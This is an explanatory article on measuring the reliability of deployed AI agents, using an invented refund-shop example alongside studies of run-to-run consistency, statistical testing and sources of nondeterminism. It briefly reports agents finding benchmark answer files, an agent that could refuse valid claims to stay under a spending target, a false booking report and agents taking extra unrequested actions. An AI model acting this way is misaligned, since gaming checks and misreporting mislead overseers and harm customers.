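# Decision reliability of deployed AI agents

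## What it means for an AI agent to be reliable in a given use

An AI agent is a language model set up to use tools over several steps to pursue a goal. Besides producing text as a chatbot does, it can look up an order, send an email or change a record in a database. Businesses have adopted agents quickly. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on an internal platform, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026), a working draft from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. The reliability of an agent is its ability to perform as required, under stated conditions, over a stated period. An agent that succeeds at a task today may fail at the same task tomorrow. Engineers have measured the reliability of aircraft, reactors and ordinary software for decades, but they have only recently begun to measure that of agents.

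The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently on a person's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own steps and use of tools. Under both definitions, an agent has a model and a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish, and its trajectory is the full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool responses. A trajectory can end in a false report. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports a booking at the end of a run, where the check is whether the reservation exists in the database.

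An online shop might use an agent to decide 1,000 refund requests a day. For each request, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and delivery record, compares them with the shop's refund policy, and then pays or refuses. In this invented example, a wrong decision costs the shop $50 on average, whether the agent pays an invalid claim or refuses a valid one, and having a person review a decision costs $4. If the reviewer corrects every mistake, a review saves money on average when the chance of a wrong decision is above 8%, since 8% of $50 is $4.

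### Requirements, conditions and period

The engineering definition of reliability, from the international standard ISO/IEC TS 5723, is the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given interval of time and under given conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, adopts this definition. NIST is now revising the framework. A second standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines reliability more loosely as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", wording that the Indian standards body BIS quotes. It doesn't specify conditions or a period, so it gives the shop much less to check.

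The shop has to decide what counts as a failure before anyone can count failures. Wrongly paying or refusing a refund is an obvious failure, but the agent may also reach the right decision improperly, for example by skipping the identity check because the customer volunteered an order number. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that takes a similar shortcut. The caller in the example is the account holder, so no harm follows, but anyone who guessed a booking reference could exploit the same shortcut. If 30 of 1,000 refund decisions are wrong and another 50 are right but lack the identity check, the failure rate is 3% or 8%, depending on whether a skipped check counts as a failure. The shop should write down that rule beforehand. The rule also has to cover deferral, which means passing a case to a person instead of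 deciding it, because an agent that defers every case never makes a wrong decision.

The conditions are the agent's context of use: the tasks, users, tools, rules and stakes for which the shop deploys it. One part of this is easy to overlook, namely how often each kind of request turns up. Reliability engineers call that the operational profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) treats it as a list of probabilities, one for each kind of request, which a team can estimate from a usage log after sorting the requests into groups of similar difficulty. The overall failure rate is then a weighted sum. With *pₖ* for the share of requests of kind *k* and *fₖ* for the agent's failure rate on that kind, it is Σ *pₖfₖ*. The refund agent might look like this:

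| Kind of request | Wrong decisions | Share in autumn | Share in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel never arrived | 1% | 70% | 40% |
| Goods arrived damaged | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| Partial return of a discounted bundle | 30% | 10% | 35% |
| **Wrong decisions overall** | | **4.7%** | **12.2%** |

The agent is the same in both columns, but its mistakes cost the shop $2,350 a day in autumn and about $6,100 a day in January, when gift returns come in. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives a real example of the same effect. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability varies widely with the assumed mix of the two.

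The operational profile also explains why testing an agent only on hard cases reveals little about its reliability. Zhao cites an old study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the known faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that surfaces every five years would prevent 0.2. A shop that tests its agent on the hardest refund disputes it can invent will get useful information about where the agent fails, but won't learn how often customers will encounter those failures.

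Researchers disagree about how far this framework applies to agents. Rabanser and colleagues argue that it does not yet transfer directly, because a general agent may meet any web page, tool or instruction, which leaves no fixed distribution of requests over which to compute a failure rate, and because people don't agree on what counts as a failure. Zhao answers that the concepts still apply and only the modelling gets harder. Zhao's view seems workable for a refund agent with one policy and months of logged requests, but the doubts of Rabanser and colleagues weigh more for an assistant that browses the open web for anyone who asks.

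Reliability also depends on the period considered, because a low failure rate per decision can still make a mistake likely over a day's work. If 99% of decisions are right and mistakes are independent of each other, the chance of making 1,000 decisions in a day without a mistake is about 1 in 23,000. At 99.9%, it is only 37%. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) adapts the engineering definition in another way, replacing calendar time with the duration of the task, which suits agents that work for hours on one job better than agents that handle refunds. The period also limits how long a reliability claim remains valid. Hsu and colleagues attach every claim to one exact deployment (the model version, tools, permissions and environment) and list changes that can void or narrow it, such as a model update, a new tool or wider credentials.

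With all three parts in place, the shop can replace "Our refund agent is reliable", which no one could test, with a claim that could turn out to be false. It could say, for example, that fewer than 3% of the agent's decisions will be wrong or lack an identity check, given last quarter's mix of requests, this model version and the current refund policy. The claim would apply from now until the end of December, or until the model, tools or policy change.

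### Four dimensions

Even a well-specified failure rate doesn't describe what the failures are like. Rabanser and colleagues found four concerns that recur, under different names, in how aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and industrial process control handle reliability.

Consistency means behaving the same way when the same task is repeated under the same conditions. US aviation regulators require flight-critical software to execute deterministically, because a system that performs well on average but varies widely is hard to plan around. A refund agent would be inconsistent if it approved a request on three of five identical attempts and denied it on the other two, so that customers with the same claim got different answers. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recounts a similar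 case in public service, in which New York City's chatbot for businesses gave ten journalists differing, and incorrect, answers to one question.

Robustness means maintaining performance when wording, tools or surroundings change in ways that should not matter. Aircraft sensors, for example, have to pass tests in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. A robust refund agent would perform just as well if the warehouse system started writing "Jan 15, 2025" instead of "2025-01-15", or if a customer typed "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

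Predictability concerns whether people can tell in advance when the agent is likely to fail, chiefly from the confidence it reports. That confidence can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If an agent is well calibrated, the decisions it rates at 90% are right nine times in ten. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the cases the agent gets right from those it gets wrong. Nuclear engineers also try to anticipate failures, by modelling thousands of ways a reactor can fail. Air Canada's chatbot gave no indication of its confidence when it wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after travelling. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages.

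Safety, in the narrow sense used here, means bounded harm. It depends on how often the agent breaks a rule it was meant to keep and how bad the result is. It excludes deliberate attacks and the larger question of whether an AI system has acceptable values. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Refunds carry smaller stakes, but refunding $20 too much still differs in severity from revealing one customer's address to another. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, published on a Princeton dashboard, reports that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in tests on simulated airline customer service.

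Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one overall score but leave safety out, because serious violations are rare and an average would hide them. They score safety from 0 to 1, as one minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% therefore scores 0.99, even though it would cause about ten catastrophes a day at 1,000 requests a day. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety in the average would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a hard limit that high scores elsewhere cannot offset. Hsu and colleagues likewise refuse to issue a reliability profile when an agent fails a safety minimum, whatever its average performance.

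The four dimensions are one possible list, as its authors admit. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) keeps all four and adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the world or retain memory. None of these dimensions replaces the weighted failure rate, because they describe how an agent behaves, and the shop still needs its own mix of requests to work out what that behaviour will cost.

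### Two agents that are right 80% of the time

Suppose two refund agents each score 80% on an ordinary benchmark. The first gets every request right except partial returns of discounted bundles, which make up a fifth of requests and which it always gets wrong. The shop knows this. The second has a 20% chance of making a wrong decision on any request, whatever its kind, and may give a different answer if it tries again.

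With the bundle-blind agent, the shop adds one rule to the scaffold to send bundle returns to a person. That means 200 reviews, which cost $800 a day, and the remaining 800 decisions are right. With the erratic agent, no rule can identify the bad decisions. Without review, its mistakes cost $10,000 a day. Reviewing 200 requests chosen at random lowers the total to $8,800, because 160 mistakes remain. Every request carries a risk above the 8% threshold, so reviewing all of them is cheapest, at $4,000 a day.

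The shop could run the erratic agent five times on each request and take the majority decision, which would raise accuracy to about 94% if the runs fail independently. Voting would not help an agent that makes the same mistake every time. The agent that consistently gets bundles wrong costs little to manage only because the shop knows about that weakness. If nobody had noticed, it too would cost $10,000 a day, and the same customers would lose out every time they asked again. For this reason, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to have evaluators report how results vary on each task as well as the average.

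### Assistance and automation

Reliability matters more when an agent automates a task than when it assists a person. A person can approve, edit or reject an assistant's proposal before anything happens, but an automating agent's output is the final action. Rabanser and colleagues credit human review for the wide adoption of AI coding assistants despite their uneven reliability. They conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without human review.

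In the shop example, an agent that is 90% accurate and acts alone makes 100 mistakes a day, which cost $5,000. Full review costs $4,000 a day and, if the reviewers are perfect, removes those mistakes. The two options cost the same at 92% accuracy, but this threshold depends on the shop's costs. If a wrong decision cost $500 instead of $50, the agent would have to be 99.2% accurate before dropping review made sense.

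Hsu and colleagues define five tiers of autonomy, ranging from assistance to automation and adapted from those for self-driving cars. In the lowest tier, the system only suggests. In the middle tier, a person approves every material action. In the next tier up, the agent handles whole cases and asks for help when it is uncertain. Hsu and colleagues see the risk at that tier in the handover. In the top tier, the agent acts without approval within limits that software enforces, and people are told afterwards. A system's stated tier is weak evidence of how people oversee it. By the paper's test, a claim that people approve each action fails if the approval logs show reflexive acceptance. Likewise, the $4 spent on refund reviewers is wasted if they click "approve" without reading.

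### Two objections

Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy guarantees reliability only when it is perfect. An agent that is always right is also consistent, and it can truthfully report full confidence every time. Short of that, two agents with equal accuracy can fail as differently as the two refund agents above. *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the work by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, estimates that for high-stakes autonomous work, reliability stops being an issue somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach that level. Extending the recent trend in a straight line would bring full reliability within three years, but they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before.

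That forecast is the weakest part of the reply, given how fast models have advanced, but newer evidence supports the distinction behind it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and close variant of a question. The questions were single-turn, allowed no tools, and were built from prompts that at least one model had already got wrong, so the gap in everyday use may well be smaller.

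The objection is stronger for the refund shop than its critics admit. An agent that is right 99% of the time makes ten mistakes a day there, which cost $500 in total, while full review would cost eight times as much. The shop can accept not knowing which decisions will be wrong if all ten mistakes are ordinary, but not if one of them might empty an account. Accuracy alone does not show which is the case.

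The other objection is that consistency is not always a virtue. A creative-writing assistant that produces the same story every time is bad at its job. An agent that tries different routes to a solution may cope better with obstacles than one that follows a fixed plan, even if its work is harder to audit. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users of their framework can reweight or drop any dimension that conflicts with their purpose. This largely concedes the objection. If the right weights depend on the use, an overall score with equal weights can compare models in general but is a poor guide to choosing one for a particular job. The refund shop always wants the same decision for the same claim, but it cares much less whether the agent checks the delivery record before or after the order, unless an auditor has to follow the steps.

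### Reliability, trustworthiness and trust

Reliability is only one part of trustworthiness. NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, including security, privacy, transparency and fairness, and treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the other six. An agent must therefore be reliable to be trustworthy, but a reliable agent can still leak data or treat some customers unfairly.

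A high consistency score does not guarantee reliability. If a shop's refund agent applies a 14-day return deadline when the policy allows 30 days, it will refuse the same valid claims every time. The agent is consistent but unreliable, because it does not perform as required. A bad requirement is a harder problem, because reliability testing takes the requirement as given and will not reveal the flaw. Suppose the shop counts a failure only when refund spending exceeds a target. An agent that refuses valid claims to stay below the target will then meet its requirement every day. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its users never intended.

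Trust is an attitude people hold towards a system, and it can rise or fall while the system stays the same. A manager who stops reading refund decisions after a quiet autumn trusts the agent more than before, though the agent is no more reliable. Trust is justified when current evidence about the system in that use supports relying on it. Once the January returns arrive, the autumn figures no longer support the manager's reliance, and 122 wrong decisions a day go out without the manager reading them.

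## Measuring whether an agent gives the same result each time

A shop that tries each test request only once can't distinguish the refund agent that consistently mishandles bundles from the one that fails erratically. It has to repeat the requests under the same conditions and check whether the same ones fail each time.

### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures. The older one, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds. It suits code-writing models, because a programmer can generate five programs, test them all and keep one that works. The newer one, pass^k, is the probability that all *k* runs succeed. Sierra introduced it in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, and credits it with turning researchers' attention towards consistency. Pass^k suits the refund shop better, because a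 customer gets only one decision.

Suppose a tester runs a task *n* times and counts *c* successes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the usual estimators, in which C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*:

- pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
- pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The tester calculates these for each task and then averages them over tasks. The denominator is the number of possible groups of *k* runs, and C(*c*, *k*) is the number of those groups that contain only successes. With ten runs and eight successes, there are 252 groups of five, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 0.22. Only two runs failed, so every group of five includes at least one success and the estimate of pass@5 is 1.

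It is tempting to take the observed success rate and raise it to the fifth power, which would give 0.33 here. On average that comes out too high, because the fifth power inflates lucky samples more than it shrinks unlucky ones. A worse mistake is to average over tasks first and apply the power afterwards, which treats every agent as if it were the erratic one. Over many runs, the two refund agents look like this:

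| | Bundle-blind agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (pass@1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Extra attempts neither help nor hurt the bundle-blind agent. The erratic agent's 0.33 is the chance that five customers with identical claims would all get the right decision. That chance is 0.64 for two customers and 0.11 for ten, so a pass^k figure means little without its *k*, and figures for different values of *k* aren't comparable.

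An agent can have a low pass^k because it is inconsistent or because it consistently fails on many requests. An agent that always gets the same third of requests right and always gets the rest wrong is perfectly consistent, but its pass^5 is 0.33.

### A score for consistency alone

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from accuracy, using a score they call outcome consistency. For each task, they take the success rate *p* over repeated runs and compute (2*p* − 1)², then average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half the runs succeed. A success rate of four in five scores 0.36, and three in five scores 0.04. Over many runs, the bundle-blind agent scores 1 and the erratic agent scores 0.36.

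The score is easier to interpret when converted to the probability that two runs of a task end differently. That probability is 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the score, (2*p* − 1)², is one minus twice that probability. A true score of 0.36 therefore means that two attempts at the same request end differently 32% of the time.

Outcome consistency figures from before June 2026 are not comparable with later ones. According to the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), the original formula gave a score of zero to every task on which the runs did not all have the same outcome, so an agent that succeeded four times in five scored the same as one that succeeded three times in five. The final version of the paper uses a corrected formula.

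The corrected score still has weaknesses. An agent that fails every task every time scores 1, so the score is only useful alongside accuracy. The score also records only whether the agent succeeded, not what it did, so a refund agent that overpays by $20 in one run and by $300 in the next counts as consistent. Princeton HAL describes the measure as a test of whether the agent returns the same final response each time, but the formula can't establish that.

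The other problem is that a small number of runs makes agents look more consistent than they are. The erratic agent has a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row on a request, and that request then scores 1. The expected score from *n* runs is

(2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*,

which for *p* = 0.8 and five runs is 0.36 + 0.128, or about 0.49. With three runs it would be 0.57, and with twenty 0.39. A tester can undo the bias by replacing an average score *S* with (*nS* − 1)/(*n* − 1). Rabanser and colleagues chose to leave it in, because they want to describe the runs they observed and not a hypothetical larger set. That is defensible for ranking models that had the same number of runs. A shop that wants to know how often two customers will get different answers should make the correction.

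### The steps taken and the resources used

Two runs can reach the same result through different sequences of actions. Rabanser and colleagues measure how similar these sequences are with two trajectory consistency scores. One compares how often each type of action occurs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The other compares the order of actions, using the Levenshtein distance (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other) divided by the length of the longer sequence. Each score is one minus the average difference over all pairs of runs.

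Suppose that in one run the refund agent looks up the order, checks the delivery record, reads the policy and pays. In another, it checks the delivery record before looking up the order. The action frequencies are identical, so the frequency score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions out of four steps, so the order score is 0.5. The shop would care more if the agent skipped the identity check in half of its successful runs. That would lower trajectory consistency, but not outcome consistency if the test checks only the final decision. Princeton HAL's *Methodology* restricts the frequency and order comparisons to successful runs because failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons.

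Resource consistency measures how much an agent's use of money, time and calls to tools or models varies across runs. For each resource, the tester divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean, then averages these ratios and raises e to the negative of that average. If a refund decision costs 10 cents on average with a standard deviation of 5 cents, the ratio is 0.5, which alone would give a score of about 0.61. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and three tool calls on one run, then 50,000 tokens and 47 calls on an identical request. They write that the score covers only successful runs, but according to Princeton HAL it covers all runs. The difference matters for an agent whose resource use rises sharply mainly on runs that fail.

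The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, trajectories and resources, so it can hide inconsistent outcomes, which matter most to the refund shop. If the erratic agent followed nearly the same steps and used nearly the same resources every time, scoring 0.95 on both measures, its overall consistency would still be 0.75, even though it decided a third of repeated claims differently.

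### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used the other 26. The protocol was to run each task five times, with one scaffold per benchmark. Where the model allowed it, the team set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to zero.

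Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and almost not at all on GAIA. Consistency was one of the areas that improved least. Agents tended to take the same types of action from run to run but in a different order, and their use of resources varied widely, especially on GAIA.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is more consistent on τ-bench than on GAIA. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5* profile gives it an outcome consistency of 0.83 on τ-bench, with 0.88 for action frequencies, 0.82 for action order and 0.84 for resources. On GAIA, the same measures in Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* table are 0.60, 0.71, 0.53 and 0.61, respectively. If the 0.60 comes from five runs, two attempts at the same GAIA question end differently about a quarter of the time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's structured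 tasks make consistent behaviour easier, which is mildly encouraging for a refund agent with a few tools and one policy.

The tables also show that an agent can score high on consistency by failing consistently. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, gets 20.5% of the τ-bench tasks right, yet Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku* profile lists an outcome consistency of 0.76. On GAIA, the least accurate agent, at 12.9%, scores 0.84 on consistency and ties with the best. Some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions than on its easier ones, probably because they failed the hard ones every time.

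Surprisingly, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. According to Princeton HAL's *Provider* table for Google, the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash has an outcome consistency of 0.86 on τ-bench, against 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at nearly the same accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

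The Gemini comparison rests on very few tasks. The dashboard's accuracy figures for the 26 verified tasks fit three runs per task, not five. For instance, GPT-5.5's 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs, but no whole number of successes in 130 runs. With three runs, a task with mixed results always scores 1/9, so the scores imply that Gemini 3.5 Flash had mixed results on four tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro on six. A difference of two tasks is weak support for a general claim about model size, although the same tendency appears elsewhere in the study.

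The same arithmetic complicates the claim that reliability has hardly improved. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency is barely above the 0.80 in Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2* profile, a difference of one task with mixed results. But GPT-5.5 must have succeeded in all three runs on 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks, a pass^3 of about 70%, while GPT-5.2 did so on only 12 or 13, or just under half. Repeatability hardly improved between the two models, which OpenAI released less than five months apart, but far more customers would have got the right result every time with GPT-5.5, which is closer to what the refund shop is paying for.

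These are not the newest models. In late November 2026, Princeton HAL still listed the same 15 and noted that the team had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8. The team had also blocked several ways for agents to find GAIA's answers, including a file that contained them and online copies of the benchmark. An agent that finds the answers on only some runs looks more accurate than it is, and may look less consistent.

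### Sixty thousand attempts at fixing software

The Princeton study covers many models with a few runs each, while Bjarnason and colleagues ran fewer models many more times. They combined three openly available models, Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check whether the agent's fix works, which produced 60,000 trajectories.

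Most published scores for such agents come from one run per task. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the total score of a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination of model and scaffold. Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym scaffold scored from 21.4% to 26.4% with nothing changed between runs. An announced improvement of two or three points could therefore be luck. Setting the temperature to zero left the spread between runs the same or made it larger, because of how providers run models. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's accuracy by 11 points with the researchers' own scaffold, nano-agent.

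Results on individual tasks varied much more than the totals suggest. With R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt, but its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 only 15.5%. This means that on 37% of problems, five attempts would include both a success and a failure. Devstral-2 with nano-agent was more accurate and more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, which leaves 27% of problems with mixed results. The paper's summary gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best and worst case, but its results section shows that this is only the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5, so the full gap between pass^5 and pass@5 is wider.

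Real agents solve some tasks nearly every time, others almost never, and the rest only on some runs, so neither of the invented refund agents is a good model of these results. If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of solving every problem, its pass^5 would be about 0.5% and its pass@5 about 88%. If it failed the same problems on every run, both would be 34.4%.

A steady total can hide that band. DeepSWE-preview's ten scores with R2E-Gym all fell between 31.6% and 37.0%, because about as many problems flipped from failure to success as from success to failure. At the refund shop, the erratic agent would likewise make between about 175 and 225 wrong decisions on most days. A manager watching that count would see a stable system, even though any given customer's result depended on chance.

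Bjarnason and colleagues also found that two runs of the same task typically first differ within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median point of difference was the fifth token at its normal temperature and the 56th at temperature zero. Everything a model writes becomes part of the input for what it writes next, so a small difference can grow. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B began with 93 identical tokens of reasoning about a bug in Django, a web framework. One run then continued with a plan to "search for" a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. The first searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, found the right location and solved the problem.

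A trivial difference can lead to opposite results, as in this example, but that is not typical. Nearly all pairs of runs diverge early, yet on 63% of problems DeepSWE-preview's five attempts would all end the same way. Different wording between runs is therefore a poor predictor of different outcomes. The findings also come from coding tasks and from models well behind the current frontier, so the exact percentages won't apply to a refund agent. A refund agent will probably still show the gap between a stable average and unstable individual results, because that gap follows arithmetically whenever an agent solves some tasks only some of the time.

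### Choosing the number of runs

How many runs a tester needs depends on the size of the difference worth detecting. Bjarnason and colleagues use a standard formula for comparing two agents, in which σ is the standard deviation of the total score between runs and Δ is the true difference between the agents:

*n* ≥ 2 × [(*z*₁ + *z*₂) × σ / Δ]²

Here *n* is the number of complete benchmark runs per agent. The value *z*₁ = 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and *z*₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The median standard deviation in their experiments was 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, detecting a five-point improvement takes two runs per agent, a two-point improvement takes nine, and a one-point improvement takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

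A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds can start with perhaps five pilot runs on its own test requests, calculate σ, and put it into the formula. The result applies only to those requests. More runs reduce the uncertainty about how the agent handles them, but not about how it handles other kinds of request.

Measuring consistency takes more runs than measuring accuracy. Estimating pass^5 requires at least five runs of every task, and with exactly five, each task counts as either 1 or 0. Ten runs give 252 groups of five to average over, which makes the estimate much finer. If that is too expensive for the whole test set, the shop could run everything three times and spend the rest of its budget on more runs of a random sample of requests. Repeating only the requests with mixed results and reporting those as the agent's overall consistency would make the agent look less consistent than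 it is.

### Comparing two versions on the same requests

When the shop considers a new version of its agent, it can give the current and new versions the same requests and compare their results on each one. This removes the variation that comes from some requests being harder than others for both versions.

With one run per version, the usual method is McNemar's test, which uses only the requests on which the versions had different results. Suppose the shop replays 500 old requests. Both versions decide the same 440 correctly and the same 20 wrongly. The new version corrects 28 of the old one's mistakes but makes 12 new ones, so accuracy rises from 90.4% to 93.6%. If the versions were equally good, each of the 40 changed results would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would then occur about 1.7% of the time, which is fairly strong evidence of an improvement.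 A test that treated the two sets of results as unrelated would give about 6%, which might lead the shop to wrongly dismiss this evidence.

McNemar's test cannot show which individual changes an update caused. If the shop ran the erratic agent twice with no update, about 160 of 500 requests would still change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A developer who mistook the second run for a new version would waste time studying those requests to find out what it had broken.

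Repeated runs help here, but they require a different test. With five runs per version, each request has a success rate for each version, and the shop can take the difference. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test drops the requests with no difference, ranks the others by the size of the change, and compares the rank totals of the improvements and the declines. Suppose eight requests changed, six for the better (by 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8) and two for the worse (by 0.2 and 0.4). The ranks of the improvements add up to 29.5 and those of the declines to 6.5. With only eight requests, a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven, so the shop needs more requests before it can call the update an improvement. It can use the same test on the cost per request, or on each request's consistency score, to check whether an update has made the agent steadier as well as more accurate.

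Neither test accounts for how serious each mistake is, so a new version that shows a significant improvement can still do more harm than the one it replaces. In July 2026 the data company Toloka compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with its predecessor on the same business workflows, found that the newer model did worse, and reviewed all 153 workflows whose results had changed strongly. In two-thirds of the regressions, the newer model had either done too much, such as creating a duplicate ticket or making further changes after the correct one, or written a wrong value. A refund agent that repeated actions in this way could pay a customer twice.

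Toloka could not rule out another explanation, that the provider had quietly changed how it served the models between the two rounds of testing. The shop can guard against this by alternating between the two versions during the same hours, so that any such change affects both.

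## Why identical requests produce different results

A refund agent can receive the same message, order record and policy twice, and pay the refund the first time but refuse it the second. Some of this variation is deliberate, because most models choose their words partly at random. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic and instructions that leave the agent several reasonable ways to proceed also cause variation. Each cause has its own remedy. Switching off the randomness is the most obvious one, but it reduces the variation less than people expect.

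### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Before drawing, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

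Suppose the refund agent gives "pay" a probability of 80% and "refuse" 20%. At a temperature of 1, it refuses one time in five. At 0.5, the software squares both probabilities to get 0.64 and 0.04, then rescales them to 94% and 6%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%, so setting the temperature to zero means always choosing that token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

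Temperature affects what agents do as well as how they phrase things. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models tasks in a simulated hospital records system and ran each task five times. Among tasks on which Llama-3.1-8B placed any medical order, two runs of the same task produced different orders 33% of the time at a temperature of 0.05 and 78% of the time at 0.7. At the higher temperature, runs differed in a code, a recorded value, a medication or a dose on 28 of 43 such tasks. The researchers acknowledge that larger models may be far more consistent.

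A lower temperature does not always help, because greedy decoding (temperature zero) always selects the most probable option, even when that option is wrong. If the agent assigns a 60% probability to refusing a valid claim, the customer gets the refund 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 and never at zero. This may partly explain why DeepSWE-preview did so badly at temperature zero in the coding experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues. Devstral-2's results barely changed, but its normal temperature was only 0.2.

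Developers can fix the seed, the number that determines which random draws the software makes. This makes the draws repeat but doesn't improve them, so a customer whose draw came out as "refuse" would be refused every time.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Greedy decoding should produce the same text every time, but on most servers it doesn't. This is because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions.

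When a computer rounds as it adds, the order of the numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it first gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. The same thing happens with the next two numbers, so the total is 100. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair rounds to 100 and the second makes 0.8, so the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real formats keep more digits but have the same problem. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run models. Adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 gives about 1.008 in one order and exactly 1 in another.

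The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch to use its graphics processors (GPUs) fully. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a sum of four numbers. When a request is alone, the software splits the sum into two pairs and adds them in parallel, because some of the GPU's cores would otherwise sit idle. When four requests arrive together, they keep the cores busy, so one core adds all of a request's numbers from left to right. The sum above would come to 101 on a quiet server and 100 on a busy one.

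Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) identifies this as the main reason hosted models vary at temperature zero. A GPU can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same result each time, which counts against many engineers' earlier explanation that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. A server that received the same set of requests would also return the same answers. The refund shop controls only its own requests, so the server's behaviour looks random to the shop.

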